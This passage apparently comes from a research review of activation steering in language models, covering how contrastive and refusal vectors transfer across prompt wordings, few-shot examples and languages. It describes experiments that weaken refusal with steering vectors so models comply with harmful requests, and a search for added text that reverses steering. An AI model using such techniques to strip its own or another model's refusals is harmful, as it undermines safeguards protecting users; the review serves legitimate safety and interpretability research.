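The vectors do worst, relative to the examples, on reversing a list, where the right output depends on every item in the input. Xiong and colleagues explain this with an exact identity for a single attention head:

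u = w·u′ + b

Here u is the head's output when the prompt contains examples, and u′ is what the output would be if the head did not attend to them. w is the share of the head's attention that goes to the rest of the prompt, and b is what the head brings in from the examples. Examples therefore add something to the output and shrink the contribution of everything else, whereas a fixed vector can only add. The task operator stores average values of w and b for every head and applies both. When Xiong and colleagues kept only the added part, at the fixed tokens around the question, accuracy on word translation in Qwen3-4B fell from 67 per cent to zero. Function vectors, which only add, still recover about half of the gain from examples on the same task in Qwen3-8B.

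The identity also suggests that with many examples in the extraction prompt, w approaches zero because almost all the attention goes to the examples, and the stored values become noisy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the operator's accuracy on two of three tasks first rose and then fell as Xiong and colleagues added examples. Averaging operators from separate batches of eight examples avoided the fall. The persona vectors of Bigelow and colleagues instead weakened at the first example and then recovered slightly, so more examples do not always make a better vector.

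### Examples in the steered prompt

All these experiments can show whether a vector transfers from one prompt format to another, usually from a prompt with examples to one without. They can't show how the effect of a refusal or flattery vector changes as the user's prompt includes more examples, because hardly any of the steered prompts contain examples and no experiment varies their number. The grid of strengths and example counts in the previous section tests this directly.

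A few of the experiments come closer to testing a vector against in-context examples. Todd and colleagues added function vectors to prompts with shuffled answers, and GPT-J's accuracy rose from 39 to 91 per cent. The shuffled examples show the layout but don't demonstrate a competing task. Hendel and colleagues used competing tasks, leaving examples of one in the prompt, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, and inserting the task vector for another, such as changing a letter to upper case. The model did the inserted task in 77 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of tasks. But a task vector overwrites the last token's activation, including whatever the examples had contributed to it up to that layer. A steering vector that is added to the activation leaves that contribution in place and has to outweigh it.

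*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* steers with prompts alone, without a steering vector, and varies the number of examples from 0 to 16. Its benchmark, SteerEval, sets targets at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to express autonomy, and its narrowest version is to use the word "self-authored". The pattern mentioned earlier, in which examples quickly help with broad targets and occasionally hurt with narrow ones, comes from a handful of selected targets. All the prompts describe the target in words, including those without examples.

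In the benchmark's main results, which compare three examples with none, adding examples usually did not lower the score. The results cover three models and three subject areas, and another model gave the answers a combined score from 0 to 4 for the target, relevance and fluency. Three examples lowered the score in three of the nine cases at the narrowest level and in one of nine at each of the other two levels. At the narrowest level, the largest drop was from 2.99 to 2.71, while one Llama score rose from 2.10 to 3.15.

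SteerEval also tests steering vectors, using prompts without examples. Difference-in-means vectors scored between 2.5 and 3.1 for broad targets, about as well as prompting. But they scored no higher than 0.39 for the narrowest targets, where prompts with three examples scored at least 2.7.

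## Experiments that change the wording around the question

Function vectors substitute for examples that the prompt lacks, but a vector that steers a chatbot away from flattery has to keep working whatever instructions surround the user's question. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built a vector under one prompt and applied it under another.

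### Adding a sentence to the prompt

Tan and colleagues used CAA to steer Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, at one fixed layer in each. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. Most come from the model-written evaluations, a collection of questions that a language model wrote to test for traits such as wanting power or following a particular religion. The original prompts open with a system message (a standing instruction) that describes the model as a helpful, honest and concise assistant. In the shifted prompts, a sentence that encourages or discourages the behaviour replaces this message or comes just before the question. For the belief that no humans are watching, the encouraging sentence is "You believe you are not being watched by humans."

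Tan and colleagues measure steerability using logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. They subtract the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that fits the behaviour, which gives the log odds between the two. They average this difference over a dataset's questions at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fit a straight line whose slope is the steerability. This slope corresponds to the constant a in the additive formula of Bigelow and colleagues, so a change of slope under a new prompt would be evidence against that formula.

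In this invented example, the second row comes from prompts with a discouraging sentence.

| Steering strength | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | −4.2 | −2.9 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Shifted prompts | −5.6 | −5.0 | −4.4 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −2.5 | 1 |

The strengths are symmetric around zero, so the slope is the sum of each strength times its score, divided by the sum of the squared strengths. That gives 14/7 = 2 for the original prompts and 7/7 = 1 for the shifted ones.

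Steerability doesn't depend on the score the model starts from. If the discouraging sentence had lowered every score in the first row by 3, steerability would still be 2, but the model would prefer the other answer at every strength in the table. Good transfer on this measure therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour appears.

A fall from 2 to 1 could mean that the old vector no longer points in the right direction, or that the new prompt makes the model harder to steer with any vector. To tell these apart, Tan and colleagues build another vector under the new prompt and rescale it to the length of the old one. Relative steerability is the old vector's steerability under the new prompt divided by the new vector's. If the new vector's steerability were 1.25 in this example, relative steerability would be 0.8, and most of the loss would come from the prompt rather than from a mismatched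 vector.

Across the datasets, the rank correlation between steerability on the original prompts and on the shifted ones was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so behaviours that steered well under one prompt tended to steer well under another. Rank correlation doesn't measure whether the effect keeps its size, and it would be perfect even if every steerability halved. On average steerability did fall, especially in Qwen, and a few behaviours lay far from the trend. Datasets that barely steered under either prompt also raised the correlation.

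Transfer was somewhat worse when the added sentence changed the unsteered model's answers more. The correlation between the size of that change and relative steerability was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The change in answers correlated much more strongly with the cosine similarity between the vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), at −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen. A prompt that changes what the model does tends to change the vector an experimenter would extract, but the old vector often still works. Tan and colleagues nevertheless see a problem for practical use, because people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

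### Inputs that steering pushes the wrong way

An average slope can hide questions with a negative slope, on which the vector makes the intended answer less likely. Tan and colleagues call these questions anti-steerable, and found some for every behaviour when they fitted a line to each question separately. Even with the prompt unchanged, almost half of the questions in several datasets were anti-steerable, about as many as would be expected from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

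Braun and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets. Steering at strength 1 shifted the log odds the wrong way on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst.

The answer format accounts for part of this. Tan and colleagues balanced the contrast pairs so that A and B matched the behaviour equally often, which should stop the vector from encoding a letter. But the vector for accepting a neutral change of goals still worked better when B was the matching answer, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Balancing the data again can't fix this, nor can correcting for a model's general tendency to choose one letter, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. In some datasets, the letters and the choice between "yes" and "no" explain a large part of the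 variation between questions, but in others most of it remains unexplained.

Anyone testing a new kind of prompt should therefore also count how often steering backfires on the old prompts. If it backfires on a third of Arabic questions, that shows a failure of transfer only when it backfires on a smaller share of the English ones.

### Different directions with similar effects

Braun and colleagues varied the extraction prompts instead and kept the test prompts the same. Their seven types of extraction prompt combine up to three parts: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five in-context examples. If the answer letter is left out, the two texts in a contrast pair have to differ in the instruction or the examples. They built each vector from 250 samples and tested it on 500 questions.

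Every type of prompt raised the average log odds of the intended answer, and none was clearly the best. But the vectors that different prompt types produced from the same samples varied in direction, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The most similar vectors came from prompts that included the answer letter along with an instruction, examples or both. Braun and colleagues suggest that vectors with and without the letter differ because predicting a letter is a different task from processing one already in the prompt.

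Sampling noise can't explain angles this wide, because repeated draws of 200 to 500 samples for one type of prompt gave vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.99. With only 5 to 30 samples, the vectors for a single type varied so much that any real difference between types couldn't be detected.

Vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect, as in the earlier two-number example, so low cosine similarity is poor evidence that a vector will fail. Agreement among the contrast pairs used to compute a single vector seems to be a better indicator of whether it will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that related measures of separation predict steerability across model families.

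Braun and colleagues tested all their vectors on the same plain questions, so the similar performance does not show that a vector still works when the user's prompt changes. They also used one model and only multiple-choice answers.

### Realistic questions

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger change. The study built CAA vectors from the model-written evaluations and tested them on 540 new questions like those users might ask. The questions cover nine behaviours, including five personality traits, political bias and seeking power. Half offer a choice between two courses of action and half are open-ended. One question is whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their team.

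On unused questions from the original collection, the vectors worked at positive strengths up to about 2 in Llama 3 8B and about 6 in Llama 3 70B. At higher strengths, the models began to produce gibberish. On the realistic questions, the vectors made no obvious difference at any strength. Hao and colleagues saw at most a faint upward trend in the behaviour score between strengths of −2 and 2.

This is the most pessimistic result in this group of experiments, but the test was fairly coarse. Llama 3 70B scored each answer for coherence and for how strongly it showed the behaviour, and Hao and colleagues did not check these scores against human ratings. They averaged the scores over all nine behaviours, so one or two vectors might have worked without changing the average much. Another language model wrote the questions, so they only imitate what users ask.

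On the original kind of question, vectors from 160 contrast pairs steered almost as well as vectors from all 800, and in a finer sweep the effect levelled off at around 80 to 100 pairs. Vectors from very few pairs seriously damaged other abilities. At strength 2, a vector from a single pair lowered the 70B model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 60 per cent, while one from 55 pairs lowered it by 7 per cent. In the 8B model, the loss was 31 per cent with one pair and 5 per cent with three, and with five or more the score rose slightly above the unsteered baseline. Hao and colleagues also found that the larger model's text stays coherent under stronger steering, which is hard to reconcile with its greater losses on the exam.

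The 80 to 100 pairs are enough for questions like those in the extraction set, but adding more pairs can't make multiple-choice questions resemble a user's request. Since the vectors had no clear effect on the realistic questions, this experiment doesn't show how many pairs they would need.

Hao and colleagues also ran an automated search for added text that would make a steered model give the opposite answer. They found some, mostly garbled phrases about having reconsidered after further reflection. Such text is unlikely to appear by accident.

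### Rephrased instructions for a logic task

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They study a bias in which a model accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion sounds true. For example, the model might accept that some students are professors because all students read and some readers are professors. The model has to label each argument valid or invalid by its form alone. The steering vector is the mean activation on arguments the model labels correctly minus the mean on those it mislabels.

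Valentino and colleagues measure the bias by averaging two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid ones. Steering Llama 3.2 1B raised its accuracy from 58 to 74 per cent and cut the bias from 44 points to 6. Their main score is accuracy divided by bias, which can exaggerate the method's benefit when the bias is small. In Gemma 2 9B, this score more than quadrupled although accuracy fell from 85 to 83 per cent.

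They then had GPT-4.5 write new versions of the instruction, but kept the vector built with the original. One version asks the model to analyse the formal logical structure, and another asks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. When each argument was paired with a randomly chosen version, steering remained about as effective in the three models they tested. However, they tried the whole range of strengths again, and the best strength changed. The experiment therefore shows that the old direction is still useful after rephrasing, but not that the old strength would have been good enough.

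In-context examples had a larger effect on the best strength. Adding four solved arguments to the prompt moved it from −1.5 to 0.9 in Qwen 2.5 7B and changed its sign in three of the eight models. Positive strengths generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments and negative strengths improved it on valid ones, so the vector seems to push the model partly towards one of the two labels. Which push helps depends on which label the model already overuses. The best strength likely shifted because examples can change which label the model overuses without changing what the vector does. The vectors may also differ between the two settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

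In two models, no fixed steering strength helped on prompts without examples. In these cases, Valentino and colleagues chose the sign of the steering separately for each argument by comparing its activation with stored activations from valid and invalid arguments. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 78 to 93 per cent.

Steering had mixed effects on other reasoning tasks. On one set of multi-step deductions, the vector for syllogisms improved accuracy by 4 percentage points in Llama 3.2 1B and 3 in Qwen 2.5 7B, but lowered it by 10 in Gemma 2 9B. Valentino and colleagues also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. It rose by 2 to 4 per cent in Llama and Qwen and by 9 to 12 per cent in Gemma, across English, Chinese and German. The vector came from English arguments, so this is some evidence that its side effects stay modest in other languages,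 but perplexity does not measure whether the vector reduces the bias there.

### Why the results differ

Two further experiments help explain why a vector can keep working under new instructions but fail on new questions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested 4,032 transfers between differently worded prompts for simple tasks, such as from "The opposite of X is" to a direct question about the antonym. Where a vector worked at all, it lost little accuracy. On the best tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, the loss was under 10 percentage points, and the largest loss was 18 points, for translation into Spanish.

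Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, changed the task itself. They built vectors for 36 writing styles, tuned the layer and strength on short questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and then had the steered models write summaries and emails. Many styles were weaker on these new tasks. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred badly in both models, but the tweet style became much stronger.

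| Experiment | What changes | Strength on the new prompts | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | One added sentence | Same seven strengths | Logits of two answers | Mostly transfers, with a weaker effect |
| Valentino and colleagues | Wording of the instruction | Chosen again | Accuracy and bias | Transfers |
| *Steerable but Not Decodable* | Wording around a single word | Chosen again, with the layer | Correct word | Transfers where steering works at all |
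| Subbiah and colleagues | The writing task | Kept | Ratings by language models | Depends on the style |
| Hao and colleagues | The questions and the form of answer | Full range tried | Ratings by a language model | No clear effect |

Retuning the steering strength can't be the main reason these results differ. Hao and colleagues tried strengths from −10 to 10 and still found no clear effect, whereas Tan and colleagues kept their strengths fixed and mostly saw transfer. Retuning probably does make the results of Valentino and colleagues and of *Steerable but Not Decodable* look better than they would with fixed settings. Ding and colleagues use a stricter test, changing the role and template while holding the strength fixed.

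Steering can follow an answer's letter more than its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with A, B and C always standing for these labels in that order. They then reassigned the letters and kept the vector and strength the same. If steering acted on meaning, it would now favour the new letter for "expected". Averaged over four models, it mostly kept favouring the old letter. With the original assignment, steering had shifted the score difference between the two answers being compared by 4.6. After reassignment, the shift was still 3.0 to 4.1 when measured by the old letters, but −1.0 to 2.2 when measured by the intended meaning. On another task, judging actions as bad, ok or good, steering followed the meaning more than the letter.

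Gao and colleagues did not balance the letters when they built these vectors, so the result doesn't apply directly to the work of Tan and colleagues, who did. But all the prompts of Tan and colleagues keep the same A/B format, so any part of a vector that acts on that format can carry over to the new prompt even if the behaviour does not. Gao and colleagues also tested published CAA vectors for Llama 2 in free text. The refusal vector raised the multiple-choice score without producing more refusals, and the vector for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) had a clear effect only in free text. Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate or understate a vector's effect on free text. Ratings also have problems. Subbiah and colleagues used different judge models and scales for the short questions and the writing tasks, which may account for some of the apparent loss.

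The size of the wording change seems to best explain why the results differ. Tan et al. and Valentino et al. leave the question and the possible answers unchanged, while Hao et al. replace both. Smaller studies are consistent with this. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing the example requests had little effect on steering a model's choice of software tool, and making them ambiguous weakened it most. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), interventions still mostly worked on phrasings left out of the extraction prompts, though less often. But these experiments also used different models and behaviours, so a better test would take one vector and change the instruction, the question and the answer format one at a time.

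### From wording to language and shot count

Translating a multiple-choice question preserves its content and answer format, so in that respect it is a smaller change than the one Hao and colleagues made. But it replaces nearly every token, far more than any English paraphrase does. Success with rephrased English instructions and failure on realistic English questions are therefore both weak evidence about whether a vector will work in Arabic.

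Evidence on shot count is even more limited. Valentino and colleagues included examples in the steered prompts but compared only zero and four. The sign changes in their results suggest that a steering strength chosen without examples can be wrong once examples are present, even if the direction remains useful.

The weak correlations that Tan and colleagues found also suggest that a long series of examples that changes the unsteered model's answers may be riskier than a faithful translation that doesn't. Testing this requires measuring the unsteered baseline and the slope for each kind of prompt, and counting the questions on which steering backfires.

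## Experiments on refusal in other languages

A faithful translation changes a request's wording but keeps its meaning, so it can test which of the two a steering vector depends on. Most such tests concern refusal. Developers want a chatbot to decline harmful requests in every language, but they do most of the safety training in English. If a model represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests as the same direction in every language, a vector built from English prompts should strengthen refusal in Tajik too, without new training.

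A refusal vector, like a CAA vector, is a difference between mean activations, but the two means come from a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary ones rather than from contrast pairs that share a question. Experimenters take the activations near the end of the prompt, before the model answers. The vector therefore captures whatever separates the two sets, which may include recognising harm as well as deciding to refuse.

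### Fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, PolyRefuse, by machine-translating English requests into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They first measured the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that an unsteered model does not refuse. Gemma 2 9B complied with 57 per cent of the requests in Yoruba and under 8 per cent in every other language. Llama 3.1 8B's rate ranged from 2 per cent in English to 83 per cent in Yoruba, and was 29 per cent in Korean.

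They then built a refusal vector in each language from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Around the layers where the vectors worked best, those from different languages were close to parallel, with consistently high cosine similarity. Adding the English, German or Thai vector brought compliance near zero in most languages. Yoruba was again the exception. In Gemma, the English vector lowered compliance to zero in most other languages, but only from 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba.

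In experiments that weaken refusal instead, vectors from languages in which the model refuses reliably also transferred to most other languages. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found such transfer in LLaDA, a model that fills in a blanked-out answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its refusal vector worked from English to Chinese and vice versa, but had no measurable effect in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary left-to-right model. Transfer between English and Chinese is an easy case because LLaDA was trained mainly on those two languages and computer code.

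### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only language in PolyRefuse that clearly has few resources for training a model, so its odd results might be peculiar to it. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the dataset to Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian), and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The last column of the table gives the silhouette score, which measures how well the model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests.

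| Language | Compliance, unsteered | Compliance with the English vector added | Share of compliance removed | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 96% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 53% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 53% | 0.046 |

The English vector almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova takes this as a sign that the English direction has limited effect in languages that the model represents poorly. The Belarusian result extends the original claim less than it may seem, because Wang and colleagues counted Korean and Japanese as safety-aligned even though Llama 3.1 8B complied with 29 and 25 per cent of harmful requests in those languages.

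Log odds help to separate a weak steering effect from a high initial compliance rate, which are hard to tell apart in percentages. The English vector lowered the log odds of compliance by about 3.5 in Belarusian, 2.3 in Bashkir and 2.7 in Tajik. If its effect in Bashkir and Tajik had been as strong as in Belarusian, compliance would still have been about 18 and 26 per cent, because the model initially complied with nearly everything in those languages. The observed rates were 41 and 43 per cent, and the vector's weaker effect would explain the difference. Much of the apparent failure of transfer therefore seems to come from the high initial compliance rates, though these figures are rough because they treat the share of compliant answers as a single probability and the 1 per cent in Belarusian is rounded.

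Stronger steering might therefore have helped, but Ivanova gives only one result per language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) varied the strength in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They separately extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and built one vector from ten languages with plenty of text on the web. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding this vector restored many refusals in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Khmer and Amharic, but the best strength was higher than in the ten source languages. A strength tuned on English would be too low for these languages, though there were some requests the model did not refuse at any strength.

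### How well the model separates harmful from harmless requests

If the directions are parallel, something else must explain why models refuse less outside English. Wang and colleagues suggest that the activations of harmful and harmless requests lie too close together in other languages, and they measure this with the silhouette score. For a single request, let a be its average distance to the other requests in its own group, and b its average distance to the requests in the other group. Its score is

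s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score of the whole set is the average of s. With distances of 8 and 10, for example, s is 0.2. A score near 1 means two tight groups that lie far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. In Ivanova's data, a typical English request is about 64 per cent as far from its own group as from the other. For a Bashkir request the figure is about 95 per cent, so the groups are almost completely mixed.

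In these five languages the silhouette score falls as compliance rises, except that Tajik and Bashkir are swapped. But the pattern doesn't hold in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues report the score for three models. English had the highest score in all three, but Yoruba came second in two of them, even though its refusal was by far the worst. In Qwen2.5-7B, Yoruba scored 0.288, German 0.241 and Chinese 0.196. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even when that group lies close to the harmless one. The score also depends heavily on the model, since Yoruba scored only 0.085 in the larger Qwen model.

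Aziz and colleagues dispute this explanation. They measure how far each activation lies along the harmfulness direction derived from the ten high-resource languages, rather than using distances. They then compute the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 50 per cent if the direction carries no information. This probability was above 85 per cent for most languages in all three models they tested, including cases in which the model refused less than a quarter of the harmful requests. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model normally refuses, as with the lower starting score in the earlier two-number example.

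Two groups can have a low silhouette score even if a single direction separates them well, because the score uses distances over thousands of numbers, most of which reflect the topic and phrasing of a request. For steering, separation along a single direction matters more than the silhouette score.

### Whether the direction itself changes

Ivanova found parallel directions only for English and Belarusian. At layer 30, which gave the best English vector, the Bashkir vector had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with it, and the Tajik and Yoruba vectors also pointed well away from it. The Bashkir vector was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik vector at layers 20 to 25. The model may therefore represent harmfulness in these languages at different layers than in English, so an experimenter who reuses the English layer would miss it.

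Two studies of other languages disagree sharply. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. In a middle layer, the English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the harm directions in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The English difference in means was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as those in the Indian languages. The Indian languages therefore share the direction with English but have a weaker signal along it.

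Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found almost no shared direction for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculate how much of the English vector r survives in the corresponding vector q of another language:

retained share = (r·q) / (r·r)

The retained share depends on both the angle between q and r and their relative lengths. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine similarity was 0.46 and q was about 59 per cent as long as r, so the retained share was 27 per cent. In every other reported combination of model and language, it was below 10 per cent and often negative.

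These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who separated harmful from harmless requests in Swahili and Amharic using a direction taken from other languages. Sarvam-30B's high similarity may be due to its training, which covered the languages tested. The disagreement between the other two studies is harder to explain by the choice of model, since both include Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. However, they use different requests, and the figures from Oppong and colleagues all come from layer 16, which may be the wrong depth for some languages. Oppong and colleagues also didn't steer with their vectors, so a low retained share doesn't show that the English vector would fail.

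### The ceiling problem

When a model already complies with 92 per cent of harmful requests, an intervention that weakens refusal can add at most 8 points. A compliance rate of 92 per cent afterwards looks like a complete success, but may mean that nothing happened. To correct for this ceiling, Ivanova divides the change by the room that was left:

normalised effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

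An effect of 1 is the largest possible change in the intended direction, and 0 means no change. The Tajik vector had an effect of 0.00 on Tajik, and the Bashkir vector had an effect of −1.30 on Bashkir, where compliance fell instead of rising. Ivanova concludes that vectors from languages with little refusal are too weak or noisy to control refusal in any language.

Such vectors are probably poor, for three reasons. The method of Wang and colleagues discards harmful requests that the model isn't inclined to refuse, which would leave few in Tajik. The experimenter also picks the layer by how strongly each candidate vector affects refusal, and this choice is largely guesswork if the model rarely refuses. Finally, if the activations of the two groups overlap, the difference between their means is small and may mostly reflect accidental differences in topic or translation.

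However, the normalised effect magnifies noise where the ceiling is a problem, because it divides by a small number there. The −1.30 for Bashkir comes from a fall of 16 percentage points. The Tajik result depends on the 8 per cent of requests that the model refused, about 46 of 572, so a few errors by the judge could change it. The same formula gives the Tajik vector an effect of about 0.63 on Belarusian, which contradicts the conclusion that the vector fails everywhere. The vector apparently contains some information about refusal, but this is hard to detect in Tajik.

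Adding a refusal vector largely avoids the ceiling, because a high compliance rate has room to fall. The vector's effect is more limited in languages like English, where the compliance rate is only 4.9 per cent without steering and so has little room to fall.

### Refusing harmful requests without refusing everything

A model that refuses every request has a compliance rate of zero, so a test of refusal should also measure whether the model still answers harmless requests. Wang and colleagues and Ivanova both report compliance rates only for harmful requests in their experiments that add refusal vectors.

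Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, measured refusal of both harmful and harmless requests. The method raises activations that fall below a minimum level along the English refusal direction, which should suit languages with lower starting scores. At the highest setting in Qwen2.5-7B, refusal of harmful requests rose by 49 percentage points in Igala, a Nigerian language, and the model refused 6 per cent of harmless requests. In Hausa, refusal of harmful requests rose by 51 points, but the model also refused half of the harmless ones. Llama 3 8B refused at least 96 per cent of harmless requests in every language at the settings that worked best on harmful ones.

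In Arabic, steering lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and Faruna concludes that English vectors are unsafe for Arabic. But the unsteered model refused only 11 per cent of harmful Arabic requests in Faruna's test, whereas Wang and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues both found rates over 80 per cent for the same model. Faruna's result may therefore be due to the prompts or the method of detecting refusals.

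Kompella and Mahajan had better results in Sarvam-30B. They took Indian-language requests that the model had previously complied with and added the harm direction at every step of the answer. The model then refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests and only 4 per cent of the harmless ones, while a random vector of the same size produced about 13 per cent refusals. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the 65 per cent figure was 50 to 78 per cent. When they added the direction in only one pass through the model, its effect faded within about two layers.

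Aziz and colleagues add their vector only when a small classifier labels the request harmful. Their score is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, averaged over six low-resource languages. With a classifier trained only on high-resource languages, the score rose from 15 to 39 in Qwen and from 60 to 76 in Gemma, but fell from 27 to 19 in Llama. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, it reached 42 in Qwen, 80 in Gemma and 42 in Llama. They call this "few-shot", but they use the examples only to adjust the classifier, not in the prompt or to build the steering vector.

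Models don't always refuse a harmful request, even when the classifier detects it and the steering vector is applied. About two thirds of the harmful requests that Qwen still didn't refuse had been correctly labelled and steered, compared with 6 per cent in Gemma. Two findings from Sarvam-30B suggest a possible explanation. The change in its activations when it actually refuses is nearly at right angles to the harm direction, and in the last layer the components most closely tied to harmful requests are almost entirely different in English and in the Indian languages.

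### Translations and automatic judges

PolyRefuse depends on machine translation, which tends to be worst in the languages where the results are most surprising. A badly translated request may no longer look harmful, in which case the model's failure to refuse it would be due to the translation. Wang and colleagues translated the requests back into English and scored how closely their meaning matched the originals, on a scale up to 100. Dutch scored 91 and Yoruba 72. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Persian but not the three languages themselves, checked the new translations by hand and was least confident about Bashkir. The extension also covers only one model, Qwen, so the weak results for Bashkir and Tajik might be specific to it.

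Oppong and colleagues handled this better. Native speakers corrected their translations and rewrote the requests to suit local culture. The vectors from the two versions had cosine similarities of at least 0.95, so unnatural phrasing may not matter much. But part of that similarity is automatic, because they subtracted the same harmless requests when computing both vectors.

An automatic judge then checks whether each answer is a refusal. Wang and colleagues translate the answers into English and classify them with WildGuard, which Ivanova also uses. Both count any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if it is irrelevant or incoherent. In Belarusian, the compliance rate without steering was 0.24, but the rate of successful attacks was only 0.16. Some of the answers counted in the 92 per cent compliance rate in Tajik may likewise be useless rather than dangerous.

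Evaluations can also count outputs as refusals when they aren't. Faruna checked 128 outputs by hand and found that in the smaller models most apparent refusals were statements that the model hadn't understood the language. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 answers in low-resource languages, and their judge agreed with people on 88 per cent in Burmese and 97 per cent in Swahili. Most of the judge's errors were wrongly counting answers as refusals, which makes steering look more effective than it is.

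A judge's reliability in one language is also weak evidence of its reliability in another. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared a judge with native speakers of five Indian languages, using a measure of agreement that is 1 when perfect and 0 at chance level. Agreement was at least 0.85 in four of the languages but 0.56 in Telugu, mostly because of four prompts. In *AfriGuard* (2026), changing the refusal detector raised the measured refusal rates for the same answers in African languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an evaluation in Arabic whose method was supported only by evidence from English. Multiple-choice questions, such as the Chinese ones Ding and colleagues use to score refusal, don't need a judge, but a model that picks the right letter may still write a harmful answer.

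## Experiments on other behaviours in other languages

The refusal experiments translate the whole prompt and include no worked examples. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, instead put six solved problems in English before a question in another language, such as Swahili. Such prompts are practical because good worked examples are plentiful in English and scarce in many other languages. But models tend to answer less accurately than when the examples are in the language of the question.

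Kirtane and Huang also have a different aim, which is to improve a model's weak performance in a language, so they measure accuracy. The refusal experiments test whether a vector keeps its effect on a behaviour when the language changes. Other researchers steer to choose the language in which the model writes. The experiments look alike, but success at one aim is weak evidence about the others. Better arithmetic in Swahili, for example, doesn't show that an English flattery vector works in that language. And steering that makes a model answer a Swahili question in English is a success if the aim was English output, but not if it was a more cheerful answer in Swahili.

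### How to build a language vector

Kirtane and Huang first join six questions and their answers into one English text, then make a parallel text with the same questions in the target language. Any reasoning in the answers stays in English in both. They run the model on each text and average the activations over all its tokens at a chosen layer. The language vector is the mean difference over N pairs of texts:

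v = (1/N) × Σ [ average activation of the target-language text − average activation of the English text ]

As with contrast pairs, the shared content should mostly cancel, leaving the difference in language. Adding αv to the activations at the tokens of the English examples moves them towards those the same examples would produce in the target language. Kirtane and Huang also tried adding it at the question, across the whole prompt, or only at the token where the examples end. For each language, they tested these four positions with six layers and four strengths, and kept whichever of the 96 combinations did best on a separate set of questions. If none helped, they left the model unsteered.

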